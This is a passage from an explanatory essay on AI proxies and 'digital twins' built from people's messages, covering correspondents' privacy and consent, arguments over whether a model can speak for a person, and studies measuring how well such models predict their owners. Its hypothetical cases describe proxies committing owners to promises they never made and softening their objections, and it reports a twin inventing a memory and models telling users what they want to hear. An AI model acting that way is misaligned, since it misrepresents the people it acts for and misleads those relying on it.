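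Walsh accepts that the mathematics of the encryption is intact, but he worries about a "side door": investigators who cannot get a conversation from Apple could ask another company for a copy, if one exists. Proton warns that OpenAI, as an American firm, is subject to demands that it may not be allowed to disclose. Proton sells a rival AI assistant and Wire a rival messaging service, so both have reason to stress the danger. By OpenAI's account, this risk arises mainly when a user saves conversations to the cloud, and Ruth cannot find out whether Tom has done that.

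Her encrypted service thus protects her from eavesdroppers, but not from software that Tom installs. People who must keep confidences are already adjusting. The law firm Holland & Hart advises lawyers to text clients only from the firm's devices, to approve each message individually and to avoid texting about highly sensitive matters. A lawyer can raise this with a client as a professional duty, but for most people the only comparable precaution is to tell their friends less.

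### From messages to mail

On 27 October OpenAI extended the same kind of access to iCloud Mail, Apple's email service. The Messages plugin works only on a suitable Mac, but Hall (2026) reports in *iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins now work with ChatGPT* that the mail plugin works on the web, the desktop and the iPhone. The user signs in with an app-specific password, as with other outside mail programs. Voorhees (2026) reports in *OpenAI Adds iCloud Calendar and Mail Plugins and Dot Texting* that ChatGPT can then search, read, manage and send mail and look up contacts.

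Email has always passed through many companies' systems, so its senders may expect less privacy than people who text. But Hall hopes that the plugin will also work with dots, ChatGPT's proactive agents, and users can text a dot that has the same memory and plugins as in the app (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT reads Apple Messages only on request would mean much less for an agent that acts without being asked.

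### "They could always take a screenshot"

Defenders of such tools reply that Tom could always have forwarded Ruth's messages or photographed the screen. Freedom of the Press Foundation dislikes the plugin but also says that Ruth's contacts could take screenshots in Signal or any other encrypted service and store them with any cloud company. Its digital security specialist, Martin Shelton, calls this "a human trust problem" that AI amplifies.

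Ruth never had a technical guarantee that Tom wouldn't share her messages, but being able to share them doesn't entitle him to. The Jerusalem Post also describes a screenshot as one message that somebody deliberately chose to share, while a standing connection can reach a relationship's entire written record whenever anyone asks. When Tom forwards a message, he has read it and can think about whether Ruth would mind. If he asks a question of his whole archive, the software picks the passages and he may never see which ones it used, in which case he can't consider whether she would want them shared.

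Software also makes a person's records much easier to search. At five seconds per item, a person would need about 600 hours to read the Illinois archive, while the retrieval software found the 50 nearest passages in an average of 1.1 seconds. Wire concedes that people could always copy or export their messages, but few had the knowledge and patience to do it, and that protected everybody they wrote to. The US Supreme Court relied on a similar idea in 1989, when it found a privacy interest in a compiled criminal record even though the individual entries were publicly available somewhere.

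The screenshot reply is stronger against a demand that Tom get Ruth's permission for everything. People show a difficult text to a sibling and ask how to answer it, and few would call this a betrayal. Asking an AI about the same text is not obviously worse, if the company keeps no copy. Memoirists write about their families without a signed release from each relative. Giving every correspondent a veto over every use would forbid much that people accept. The objection is most persuasive when the use is continuous and covers the whole record, or when the answers go to strangers, and a proxy that talks to the public meets both conditions.

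### Asking the messaging platform to ask

Proton suggests that users consider asking their contacts for permission. Wellyanto and colleagues doubt that consent should be left to the AI program and its user, and propose building it into the messaging platforms. An AI company deals only with the person who connects an account, whereas the messaging service can already reach both people. It could tell Ruth that Tom wants to connect their thread, withhold the thread if she refuses, and cut off access if she later changes her mind.

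A notice at the top of the thread would work quite well for new messages, because Ruth would know that the terms of the exchange had changed and could decide what to write from then on.

However, the platform can withhold only what passes through it. OpenAI's Messages plugin, in which Apple had no announced part, reads a copy on Tom's disk. Apple repeatedly disabled Beeper Mini, an app that brought iMessage to Android phones, according to Engadget, but that app depended on Apple's servers. According to The Next Web, Apple has no obvious way to block OpenAI's plugin short of changing how macOS grants access to the message database, which would also break legitimate programs. Users can also export their messages, and EU law's household exemption covers most purely private use of the copy.

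Some platforms, such as Tinder and Hinge, leave the other person's messages out of their data exports. This protects matches from having their words reused, but makes the record less useful for a proxy.

Platforms also have their own interests. In August, Apple was already planning a similar feature for Siri, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation, though with processing designed so that Apple cannot see the requests. A company that enforced consent against its competitors but exempted its own assistant would gain an advantage without giving Ruth any more say, so the rule would have to cover the company's own assistant as well as its competitors'.

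Old archives are the hardest case. The Illinois messages go back to 2013, and some of the people who wrote them have died. Others must have changed numbers or closed their accounts. An opt-in rule would remove these people's messages from every archive, while an opt-out rule would count them as consenting to a request they never saw. Wellyanto and colleagues treat notice as the minimum and leave the choice of default open, because a request for permission cannot reach people who have died or lost contact.

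The conversation lengths in their archive suggest that an owner would lose less text under a strict default than it seems. A quarter of the conversations had at most two messages, half had at most five, and three quarters had at most twenty. Those three quarters together hold no more than about 31,000 messages, or 7% of the total. An owner could drop them all, along with most of the people he would struggle to find, and keep almost all the text.

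He would still have to ask permission to use more than a thousand longer conversations, although most of the text is probably in far fewer. A proxy learns the most about its owner from these conversations, and some of them are with the people who confided in him most. Some of those people are former partners who would not welcome the request, and others are friends who have died and cannot give permission.

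## The case that a model of a person is not that person

Suppose that Ruth and all of Tom's other correspondents let him use their messages, and that his proxy never repeats a secret. One night Ruth texts to ask whether he can drive her to the clinic on Thursday. Drawing on two years of Tom's kind messages to her, the proxy replies "of course, what time?" Tom would have written almost the same thing, but he is asleep and has promised nothing. Unless he checks the thread, Ruth will be waiting on Thursday for a ride he doesn't know about.

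Critics who hold that a model cannot speak for a person think this example shows what is wrong with proxies in general. A proxy computes what its owner would probably write, and a correct prediction of a promise, an apology or an opinion is still only a prediction. Funer and Hempeler made a similar point about patients, arguing that a prediction of a patient's choice is only evidence of that choice. On this view, people can learn something about the owner from a proxy's words but shouldn't treat them as the owner's, however accurate they are.

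### What a digital twin would have to be

Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026) argue in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* that "digital twin", a phrase that suggests the model is the person, misdescribes AI models of people. Engineers use the phrase for a computer model of a machine that is constantly updated with sensor data. A car's dashboard display qualifies, but a static three-dimensional model of the car does not, however exact it is. Engineers don't confuse a turbine with its model, but someone who chats with a friend's "twin" may well feel that she is talking to the friend.

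Calling a proxy its owner's twin implies only that the two are strongly alike, because twins are separate people. Annoni and colleagues consider three kinds of resemblance, each more demanding than the last, and find that current systems have none of them.

The least demanding standard, which they call behaviourist, is that people who know the owner should be unable to tell reliably which messages came from the proxy. Their evidence is an experiment by Eric Schwitzgebel and others, who trained a model on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings and put the same ten questions to Dennett and the model. Experts on Dennett's work and readers of a philosophy blog could usually tell his answers from the model's. The philosopher John Danaher adds in his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions, that the model sometimes fooled the experts. The model ran on GPT-3, which is several generations old. Some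 of the friends in the Illinois game also picked the proxy. This part of the argument depends on measurements that could change with the next model.

Annoni and colleagues also ask which version of a person a proxy should match, since people change and a trained model doesn't. This is a fair objection to fine-tuning but a weaker one to retrieval, because the owner can add new messages to the archive every day. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) holds that the best clone would change as the original would have, and conjectures that current clones can't do this because they don't bear the consequences of their actions, as a living person must. The paper is a research programme and has no results yet.

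The second kind of resemblance is representational, and concerns what the proxy has to draw on. To be a twin of the philosopher Derek Parfit, a system would need the memories and experiences that shaped him, and would have to act as one coherent agent in every part of his life. A model trained only on his philosophy would have no information about his passion for photography. It might still predict that he liked taking pictures because many people of his background did, but if his love of photography came from trips to Venice, the prediction would be correct without reflecting his actual reason. Even a complete archive leaves out most of a person's thoughts, because they were never written down. Coherence is also difficult, because a single model used in several relationships may reveal in one what it was told in confidence in another, while a set of separate models only looks like one agent.

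The most demanding kind is phenomenal, which would require the proxy to experience the conversation much as its owner would. Annoni and colleagues think current models almost certainly experience nothing, and they compare a proxy to an actor, who can play a character without being that character.

These arguments are against the name, and most of them would not apply to a company that sold "a chatbot that writes like you". Annoni and colleagues reply that names affect what people do. They cite an experiment in which people who read about crime described as a "virus" favoured social reform, while those who read about it as a "predator" favoured tougher enforcement. They also fear that the name will encourage developers to make a model that predicts a patient's choices talk like her, and that her relatives will then find it harder to overrule. They say an equivalent experiment on names for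 proxies would be worth doing, but nobody has run one yet.

Some critics of the word "twin" suggest "role-playing system" or, for professionals, "linguistic pattern engine". Cristina Voinea, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and Brian Earp object that a twin is a different person, while these systems simulate one particular individual, and they propose "AI SIM", for AI Simulation of an Individual Mind. *From AI SIM to AI Twinning*, by Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen, places the systems on a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation to replication. Annoni and colleagues make a more important point in passing, that a language model's output has no communicative intention behind it. If that is true, a better imitation will still lack that intention.

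### Four gaps in delegated action

The consequences of the difference between a model and the person depend on how people use the model. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes action by a person, for a person and about a person. In one of its two invented cases, a clinic runs a model of a patient, Diego, to test how he might react to a change in treatment. The model sends nothing to anyone, but it shapes what his therapist believes about him. If Diego says that involving his family would do harm and the model predicts otherwise, the therapist may come to treat his disagreement as a symptom.

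Maya is a designer and team lead. Her proxy, built from her emails, meeting transcripts and past decisions, answers messages, negotiates schedules and attends minor meetings. It acts for her, as a travel assistant does when it books a flight. But it also writes in her style and signs her name, so other people take its actions as hers. Bonagiri and colleagues identify four gaps that this creates.

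The first gap is in knowing the source of a message. A client who receives "looks good, go ahead" from Maya's address can't tell whether she wrote it, approved a draft, or never saw it. How much the client can reasonably rely on the message depends on which of these happened.

A proxy can also stay within its permissions and still act differently from the person it represents. Maya gave the proxy permission to settle scheduling conflicts, and it agrees to deliver a design by Friday. Her permission covers accepting the date, but Maya would have asked why the client needed the design so soon. Broad permissions always leave room for this because nobody can list in advance every request she would question.

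An interpretation gap concerns what people conclude about Maya herself. Suppose she thinks a colleague's design is a mistake, but the proxy turns her objection into a mild suggestion, and the colleague decides that she broadly approves. Over several months the team comes to see her as easy-going. The softened messages may also enter the archive and train the proxy to present her as conciliatory, making it more likely to soften her later objections.

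Finally, there is a liability gap. When Friday passes and the client loses money, Maya says she never agreed to the deadline, the vendor says the model adapted itself to her data, and her employer says the message came from her account. Bonagiri and colleagues worry that Maya will become a "moral crumple zone", the researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controlled. Courts have older rules for deciding who is bound in such cases.

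Bonagiri and colleagues call delegation common and often valuable, and they don't want to prohibit it. They argue that closer imitation makes a proxy more useful but also makes people more likely to think, mistakenly, that the owner endorses its output. A system might copy its owner's email style perfectly without any information about what the owner would stand by on reflection.

### Stand-ins that never impersonate

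One response is to allow the proxy but forbid it to pass for the person it represents. Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *From Role to Person*, describe "twin agents", which represent a colleague's knowledge and views at work while she is unavailable. They say such an agent should never impersonate her or commit to anything on her behalf. They keep the word "twin" because twins resemble each other but are not the same person. Annoni and colleagues read the word in much the same way before rejecting it. Jeremy Allaire's proxy at Circle is close to this design when employees use it only to try out ideas.

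If the agent can't commit its owner, most of the authorization gap disappears, along with the worst disputes over liability. The problem of interpretation remains. Suppose a colleague asks Maya's agent whether she would drop a round of user testing, and the agent replies that she would. The colleague finds this surprising. Andersson and Elmqvist give three possible explanations:

- the agent's picture of Maya is incomplete or wrong (a schema gap)
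- the picture is right, and the colleague doesn't know Maya as well as he thought (an epistemic gap)
- the model has made something up, or is telling him what he seems to want to hear (a model artifact)

He can't tell these apart from the conversation alone. People learn where an ordinary tool fails by seeing its results, but he would need Maya's actual opinion to check the agent, and he is using it because she isn't there to give one. Doubting the agent also feels a little like doubting her, which may discourage him from saying anything.

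Andersson and Elmqvist's description of this problem as structural seems too strong, because the colleague can ask Maya on Monday. A team that did so regularly would learn a good deal about when to trust her agent. Their own remedies depend on such checks. They want an easy way to pass unresolved doubts back to the real person, and an agent that cites the document behind each answer so that the colleague can compare it with what she wrote. Their argument comes from discussions while they were designing such a system, before anyone had used it, so it is unknown how often colleagues would be misled.

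### Dennett on counterfeit people

Dennett himself wanted the law to go much further. In a May 2023 essay for *The Atlantic*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that can pass for people the most dangerous artefacts in human history. He wanted to outlaw both making them and "passing along" those made by others. His ban would cover every AI that poses as a human, whether it imitates a real person or an invented character.

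Dennett compares fake people to counterfeit money, which societies punish severely because it destroys the trust that trade relies on. In Danaher's reconstruction of the rest of the argument, people instinctively trust anything that behaves like a person. Once fakes are common, people have to check whether everyone they meet online is real, and the companies that control the fakes can exploit that trust to manipulate them. Some people will give up checking and become passive. Democracy eventually fails too, because it needs informed and active citizens.

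Several commentators accused Dennett of contradicting himself. His "intentional stance" holds that if the best way to predict a system is to treat it as having beliefs and desires, then in an important sense it has them. On that view, a convincing artificial person would not seem to be a counterfeit. Danaher rejects the accusation, arguing that being a person takes more than having beliefs, and that many persuaders controlled by one company would be dangerous even if they were human. The accusation matters even less for personal proxies, because any beliefs Tom's proxy had would be its own, and it would still not be Tom.

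The comparison with money fits an authorised proxy only loosely. Danaher discusses a comment by Tim Worstall, who distinguishes false coins that contain too little precious metal from those struck by somebody other than the sovereign. A proxy that a stranger builds of Tom is like the second kind. One that Tom builds and sends out under his own name is more like the debased coins that sovereigns often issued to pay for wars, because it comes from the right source but contains less than the people who accept it suppose. This still damages trust, but mostly trust in Tom, which he has an obvious reason to protect. Dennett's fear of mass manipulation applies much better to a company that runs a million such proxies than to one man who neglects his friends by using one.

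### Conditions for a permissible duplicate

Danaher also worked on an alternative to a ban. In 2024 he and the philosopher Sven Nyholm proposed what they call a minimally viable permissibility principle, a set of conditions meant to satisfy people with very different moral views. They speak of "digital duplicates", and hold that making and using one is permissible if:

- the person copied gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use
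- it does at least some good
- the people who deal with it know what it is
- somebody takes appropriate steps to reduce the risks
- the situation isn't one that calls for the real person

Consent has to be renewable, so the owner can inspect the duplicate before its release and withdraw it later. Danaher and Nyholm expect the fourth condition to be the hardest to meet, because digital files are easy to copy and hard to destroy. They illustrate the fifth with a man who is too busy to talk to his spouse in the evenings and has a duplicate do it. She can tell the duplicate about her day, but the point of the conversation was for him to listen.

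The five conditions are offered as sufficient, so a duplicate that fails one might still be acceptable in some circumstances. Meeting all five also doesn't make a duplicate a good idea. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* treats the conditions as indispensable but calls for enforceable legal rights to back them. A more basic weakness is that Tom's proxy could meet the consent condition without anyone asking Ruth, whose interests would count only under the condition on reducing risk.

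### Whether a label is enough

Dennett uses the harshest language but has the most faith in labels. His remedy is modelled on the EURion constellation, a pattern that protects most of the world's banknotes. Computer scientists would build a similar watermark into AI output, and phones and televisions would detect it and interrupt with a warning. He wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who removed the mark, and he wanted makers to be liable for their products. A clearly marked imitation is hardly a counterfeit, so his ban seems to allow most openly labelled proxies. Danaher wonders how long such watermarks would remain effective.

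The others regard a label as necessary at most, not sufficient. Bonagiri and colleagues say it closes what they call the source gap but leaves three other gaps open. A client who knows that Maya's proxy accepted the Friday deadline still doesn't know whether Maya would have accepted it. The ten requirements they propose for high-risk systems include labels for a proxy's actions, separate consent for separate uses, logs, and a way to retire an outdated model. Andersson and Elmqvist object that a general badge isn't informative enough, because it doesn't distinguish what the agent is passing on from what it is guessing. Annoni and colleagues argue that the wording itself can do harm. The label "You are talking to Maya's digital twin" discloses that Maya is absent but also encourages people to treat the answer as hers.

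Danaher and Nyholm's neglected spouse is the clearest counterexample to relying on disclosure alone, because she is neglected even though she knows she is talking to a duplicate. A customer who asks a labelled Lennybot about peanut brittle has no such complaint. *Ethics of 'digital duplicates' or AI simulations of real people* (2026), by Hurshman, Voinea and 21 others, including Nyholm and Schwitzgebel, treats duplicates as tools for particular settings and gives transparency, authenticity and other values different weight in, say, medicine and entertainment. That seems right, although whoever writes the rules for each setting still has the difficult job of weighing those values. Some governments have begun to require labels, but whether people notice them is a separate question.

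### What owners and their friends fear

A proxy may harm its owner as well as the people who deal with it. Dongwook Yoon and colleagues at the University of British Columbia presented 20 people of varied ages and backgrounds with eight imagined scenarios involving AI clones, and asked how they would feel and how the clones might affect their relationships. The researchers report in The Conversation that participants feared the clone itself and what others might do with it, including using it to replace them, a fear they named "doppelgänger-phobia". Participants also worried that being copied would make them less of an individual and disturb their sense of being one person ("identity fragmentation"). Finally, they worried that clones of people they already knew ("living memories") might misrepresent those people, or that they might grow too attached to the clones.

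A study of twenty people can identify kinds of fear, but it is far too small to estimate how common each one is. The participants were also reacting to stories, and in 2023 few of them could have met a convincing clone. People often dread a technology and then get used to it, but they also fail to foresee harms that appear only with use.

A later study, *Social Media Clones* (2025), suggests one such harm. Participants considered designs for clones that would talk to others on their owners' behalf, and some could imagine starting to behave more like the clone. This seemed acceptable if the clone was closer to the person they wanted to be, and one participant called it "personal growth". But owners might also change to match what other people came to expect from the clone, even if this didn't fit how they saw themselves, and participants felt that this threatened their identity and control.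 Maya would face this pressure if her team got used to the agreeable version of her.

Better imitation won't necessarily calm these fears. Andersson and Elmqvist cite design workshops on AI copies of managers, which found that higher fidelity may unsettle people more than it reassures them. For friends, the loss may be simpler. *Digital Duplicates, Relational Scarcity, and Value* points out that limited time and emotional energy restrict how many relationships people can sustain, and how deeply. Tom's proxy can hold any number of conversations at once, but Ruth gets none of his limited attention by talking to it, and she valued his replies partly because he had given them some of that attention.

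### Secretaries, ghostwriters and spokespeople

Defenders of proxies can answer that people have long let others speak for them. Politicians read out speeches they didn't write, and secretaries decline invitations in their employers' names. A spokesperson answers questions the minister has never heard, without anyone thinking that an impostor has replaced the minister.

In each of these cases, though, somebody decided on the words. The politician reads the speech, can cut lines from it, and makes it hers by delivering it. The spokesperson appears under her own name and can say that she will have to check. The closest case to a proxy is the secretary who knows her employer's style so well that she answers and signs letters he never sees. But when she accepts an invitation for him, she understands that she is doing so, has a reason for it, and will probably put it in his diary. If accepting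 was a mistake, he can ask her why she did it, and she can answer for it.

When no one reads a proxy's messages before it sends them, no one is in the secretary's position. Tom decided to switch the proxy on, and the vendor decided how to build it, but neither decided to drive Ruth to the clinic. The model picks each token of its reply at random, according to probabilities it has computed. Suppose it would agree to Ruth's request seven times in ten and otherwise make an excuse. Whether she gets her lift then depends on the draw, and none of Tom's reasons explains the difference. Even if the model does decide in some sense, the decision is the model's and not Tom's.

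Engineers can narrow this difference by making a proxy write every commitment into Tom's calendar, ask him when the probabilities are close, and draft replies for his approval, which would put him in the politician's position. Tom could also settle some matters beforehand. An automatic out-of-office reply counts as its owner's words because he wrote them, and an instruction to accept any meeting before noon is his decision even if software applies it. He might also announce that his friends may hold him to whatever the proxy agrees to. Ruth could then fairly complain if he didn't turn up, but her grounds would be his announcement, which would bind him just as firmly if the proxy wrote nothing like him.

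An advance undertaking of this kind works for lifts, meetings and prices, where the important thing is that somebody keeps to the arrangement. It works much less well for apologies and condolences. If Tom forgets the clinic and his proxy tells Ruth how sorry he is, she learns at most that he would be sorry if he knew he had forgotten.

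## How closely a proxy matches its owner

Even though an apology from Tom's proxy is not Tom's own, Ruth might want to know how often the proxy answers as Tom would. Researchers call this fidelity, and they test it in two ways. Some ask a person and a model of that person the same questions and measure how closely the answers agree. Others show the model's messages to people who know the owner, or let them chat with it, and check whether they can tell it from the owner. A proxy can do well on one test and badly on the other. When Ruth asks for a ride to the clinic, it might say yes, as Tom would, but in words he would never use, or it might say no in a voice she would take for his.

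### The 85% figure

In the best-known prediction study, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI voice interviewer to ask 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. They put each transcript into a language model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and had it answer the General Social Survey, which has tracked American opinion since 1972. Because people don't always answer such questions the same way, the participants took the survey again two weeks later. The rate at which they repeated their own answers, called test-retest consistency, serves as the upper limit for a model's accuracy. The first version of the study reported that the models matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own.

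This figure is easy to misread. The reporter who wrote Scientific American's *I Gave My Personality to an AI Agent. Here’s What Happened Next* described the two sets of answers as 85% identical. But if people repeat about 80% of their own answers, a model that reaches 85% of that ceiling matches only about 68% of them. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study on Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model, and compared it with cruder methods:

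| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| The two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| The interview plus answers to other surveys | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone reaches 75% of the ceiling set by people's own consistency. A model given the interview reaches 87%, and one given both the interview and surveys reaches 92%. The most common answer is a fairer baseline than zero. From that baseline, the interview covers about half the distance to the ceiling, and the combination covers about two thirds. This is good evidence that a current model can use people's accounts of themselves to predict what they think.

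The Scientific American reporter also questioned an agent the group had made from his interview. It correctly guessed that his family had dogs when he was a child, apparently because he had described camping trips in Colorado. When he asked for an embarrassing memory, it told him about falling onto a table of snacks at a college party, which never happened. Both times, it filled a gap with something likely for a person like him, and a stranger could not have told which answer was true.

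### Nineteen new studies

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader test. The researchers used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They invited these people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and online misinformation, and 1,784 accepted. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read each participant's earlier answers and then answered the same studies as that person would. The researchers had registered 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not select favorable ones afterwards.

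They scored each answer by its distance from the person's own:

accuracy = 1 − |owner's answer − proxy's answer| / (highest possible answer − lowest possible answer)

On a scale from 1 to 7, if the owner answers 5 and the proxy answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. That looks like a high mark for a wrong answer. A proxy that answered 4 to every question would never score below 0.5, and it would average 0.714 if people's answers fell evenly across the scale. The results therefore need the same kind of comparison as the survey scores above:

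| What the model received about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Using the full record improved accuracy by 0.014 over using no personal information. Its advantage over the 14 demographic facts was so small that it could easily be due to chance.

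The other column measures how well the twins' answers reflect differences between people. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between the participants' answers and their twins' answers, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they are unrelated. An average of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for roughly 4% of the differences between people. Peng and colleagues compare this correlation to the one between height and intelligence.

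The full record clearly helped on this measure, even though it barely changed accuracy. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins built from demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full record puts the two people in the right order. That may be enough for a company that wants to know which customers are keener than others, but it is much less useful to Ruth, who needs to know whether Tom will come on Thursday.

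Earlier studies reported much higher correlations, partly because they calculated a separate correlation for each person across all the questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly that children deserve kindness than that taxes should rise, so a model that predicts only which statements are popular will correlate well with almost anyone's answers.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues found five patterns in the twins' mistakes. The first, which they call insufficient individuation, is that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than the people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answer was closer to the one the same model gave with no personal information (0.175 of the scale away) than to its owner's (0.252 away).

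Where the twins differed from the generic model, they tended to follow stereotypes. Their answers differed by only 13.2% of the scale from those of twins given just demographic facts. A twin built from 500 answers by a churchgoing engineer in Texas might still answer largely as a typical churchgoing engineer in Texas would.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics, and moderate religious attendance, a pattern Peng and colleagues call representation bias. If proxies built from messages share this bias, they will work best for the kinds of people who already own most of them.

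The fourth pattern, ideological bias, was a consistent lean in the twins' opinions. Compared with their owners' answers, the twins' answers showed more trust in other people, more willingness to pay taxes for everyone's health care, a friendlier attitude to technology, and readier acceptance of hiring algorithms. They also rated targeted advertising as less intrusive and reported less use of Netflix and TikTok.

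The last, hyper-rationality, was an excess of knowledge and logic. When questions had correct answers, the twins tended to know them all. They also resisted common biases in choice, such as the attraction effect, in which people are more likely to prefer an option when a clearly worse version of it is also offered. In a new experiment, the twins ignored a default option that swayed the participants, but they strongly followed the default in a famous published experiment, probably because its result was in the model's training data.

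Some of these distortions seem to be shrinking. In the 2026 rerun by Park and colleagues, a model given only demographic facts agreed with a generic model 75% of the time and with the actual person 61%. A model given interviews and surveys agreed with the generic model 64% of the time and with the person 73%. The richer data also closed about half of the gap on seven of the eight statistical distortions the group measured.

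Hyper-rationality, the model's tendency to favour whatever would earn the most, did not improve at all. It appeared in five economic games played for real money, in which participants decided, for example, how much to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, the combined model missed a participant's choice by 0.29 on average. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and participants' own repeat choices differed by 0.21. A proxy that bargains for its owner may therefore not be as generous, or as stubborn, as she is.

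### Whether more personal data helps

Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, tested whether twins fail for lack of information, which an owner could fix by supplying more records. They used four public datasets, including the one from the 19 studies, and twins that the original researchers had built. In all four, the average answer that other participants gave to a question predicted a person's answer better than the person's twin did. The margin was only 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100, but the average contains no information about the person. In Twin-2K-500, the average reached 92.6% of test-retest accuracy and the twins reached 89.0%.

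Ahn and colleagues then worked out how much personal information there was to find. A person's answer can differ from the average because of a lasting opinion, a passing mood or a careless click. Participants in Twin-2K-500 had answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart, which let the researchers separate lasting differences from temporary ones. About 61% of the variation around the average was stable. Most of that stable part was specific to particular questions. For example, a person might enjoy jazz more than most people do and cilantro less. The twins captured about a tenth of these specific preferences, compared with 58% for the participants' own earlier answers to the same questions.

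Richer descriptions of the person helped a little. In the data from the 19 studies, twins given no personal information explained 0.1% of the variation around the average, compared with 2.2% for twins given demographics and 4.4% for twins given the full record. In the same data, fine-tuning on participants' answers made the twins' answers vary almost as much as real people's, but the twins captured less than half as much of each person's specific preferences as before.

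This conflicts with the rerun on Claude Opus 5.5, in which interviews and surveys helped a lot. The newer model may explain some of the difference, and so may the scoring, because an average answer scores well when near misses earn most of the marks. But the most important difference is probably how relevant the personal records are to the questions. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly state the answer to about one survey question in ten and provide a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Ahn and colleagues found that their twins did far better on ten questions about the participants' own support for policies than on other questions. They could not tell whether the records lacked relevant information on the other questions or the model failed to use it.

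Other work from 2026 supports this reading. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 participants in a German household survey that has run for 41 years. They held back 183 questions and predicted the answers from the rest of the survey. Their best twins reached a correlation of 0.590, three times the figure from the 19 studies, though many of the held-back questions were probably closely related to ones the model had seen. Adding data kept improving the predictions, but the gains shrank after the most informative three quarters of the data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a system that reads the new question first, then searches the person's earlier answers for relevant evidence.

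When a model lacks relevant evidence about a person, it answers as a typical person of that type would. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two models the profiles of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, including their personal values, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the respondents' own. The models' answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the respondents' answers, but at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for people with the same profile. Respondents' own answers correlated with that typical answer at only 0.44, so the models were more typical of each group than its members were. Asking a model the same question repeatedly did not recover the individual's answer, because its answers varied far less between runs than the answers of people with the same profile vary from one another.

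*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from reconstructed behavioural experiments. The digital twins reproduced average effects but gave little information about which participants would depart from the average. Newer models and richer descriptions improved some scores but did not reliably solve this problem.

None of these studies used the kind of records from which people usually build a proxy. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked each model to complete a 60-question personality test as each person. The posts helped with some traits and models, but not consistently, and longer texts did not reliably reduce the error. The average error also hid larger errors for unusual people. GPT-4's estimates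 of openness to experience were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, which was better than a guess based on the general population. For the least open quarter of the group, they were off by about 1.1 points, which was worse than the guess.

In the Facebook study, the models also received each person's actual personality scores without any posts. Only GPT-4 turned these into a convincing set of answers, and mainly for extraversion and neuroticism. So missing information is only part of the problem. The models' difficulty in using the scores may also explain why the personality test seemed to contribute so little to the Illinois proxy. The study is limited because its Facebook users averaged fewer than 900 words each and GPT-4 is an old model. An archive of 400,000 messages is much larger, but nobody has yet shown how much of it is relevant to the questions a proxy will face.

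The evidence is mixed on whether a summary, such as a persona file, can replace the full records. In the German data, raw question-and-answer histories beat a written summary for every model when the researchers used all the information. But when Park and colleagues reduced their interviews to bullet points, accuracy fell by less than a point, from 69.4% to 68.7%. The bullet points kept the facts but removed the participants' way of speaking, so nearly everything that helps to predict an opinion must be in the facts.

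### Friends and strangers

A proxy also has to sound like its owner. Guo and colleagues tested this with several systems they had built from the volunteer's ten years of private messages. They wrote 60 questions, half everyday chat ("What news did you see recently?") and half about opinions and preferences. The volunteer and five systems answered each one. Judges then ranked the shuffled answers by how likely each was to have come from the volunteer. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and the other five were strangers who had read a basic profile of the volunteer's work, education and background.

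The strangers preferred one system's answers to the volunteer's own. That system looked up memories but had no fine-tuning. The friends ranked the volunteer's own answers first more often than any system's, and the gap between the volunteer and the best system was too large to be chance. A stranger can judge only whether an answer suits the profile, and language models are good at producing answers that do. The same ability made the survey twins so typical of their groups. So a recruiter who has never met Tom is a poor judge of his proxy, while Ruth is a fairly good one.

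The friends' rankings also support the view that fine-tuning mainly supplies style and retrieval mainly supplies opinions. One question asked whether the volunteer preferred the opportunities of big cities or the slower life of small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The model that had only fine-tuning replied, "Ah, that's a tough one. Both have their own appeal!", which reads like a text to a friend but gives no opinion. The system that combined fine-tuning with memory said that small cities were too slow, and the judges ranked it highest among the systems.

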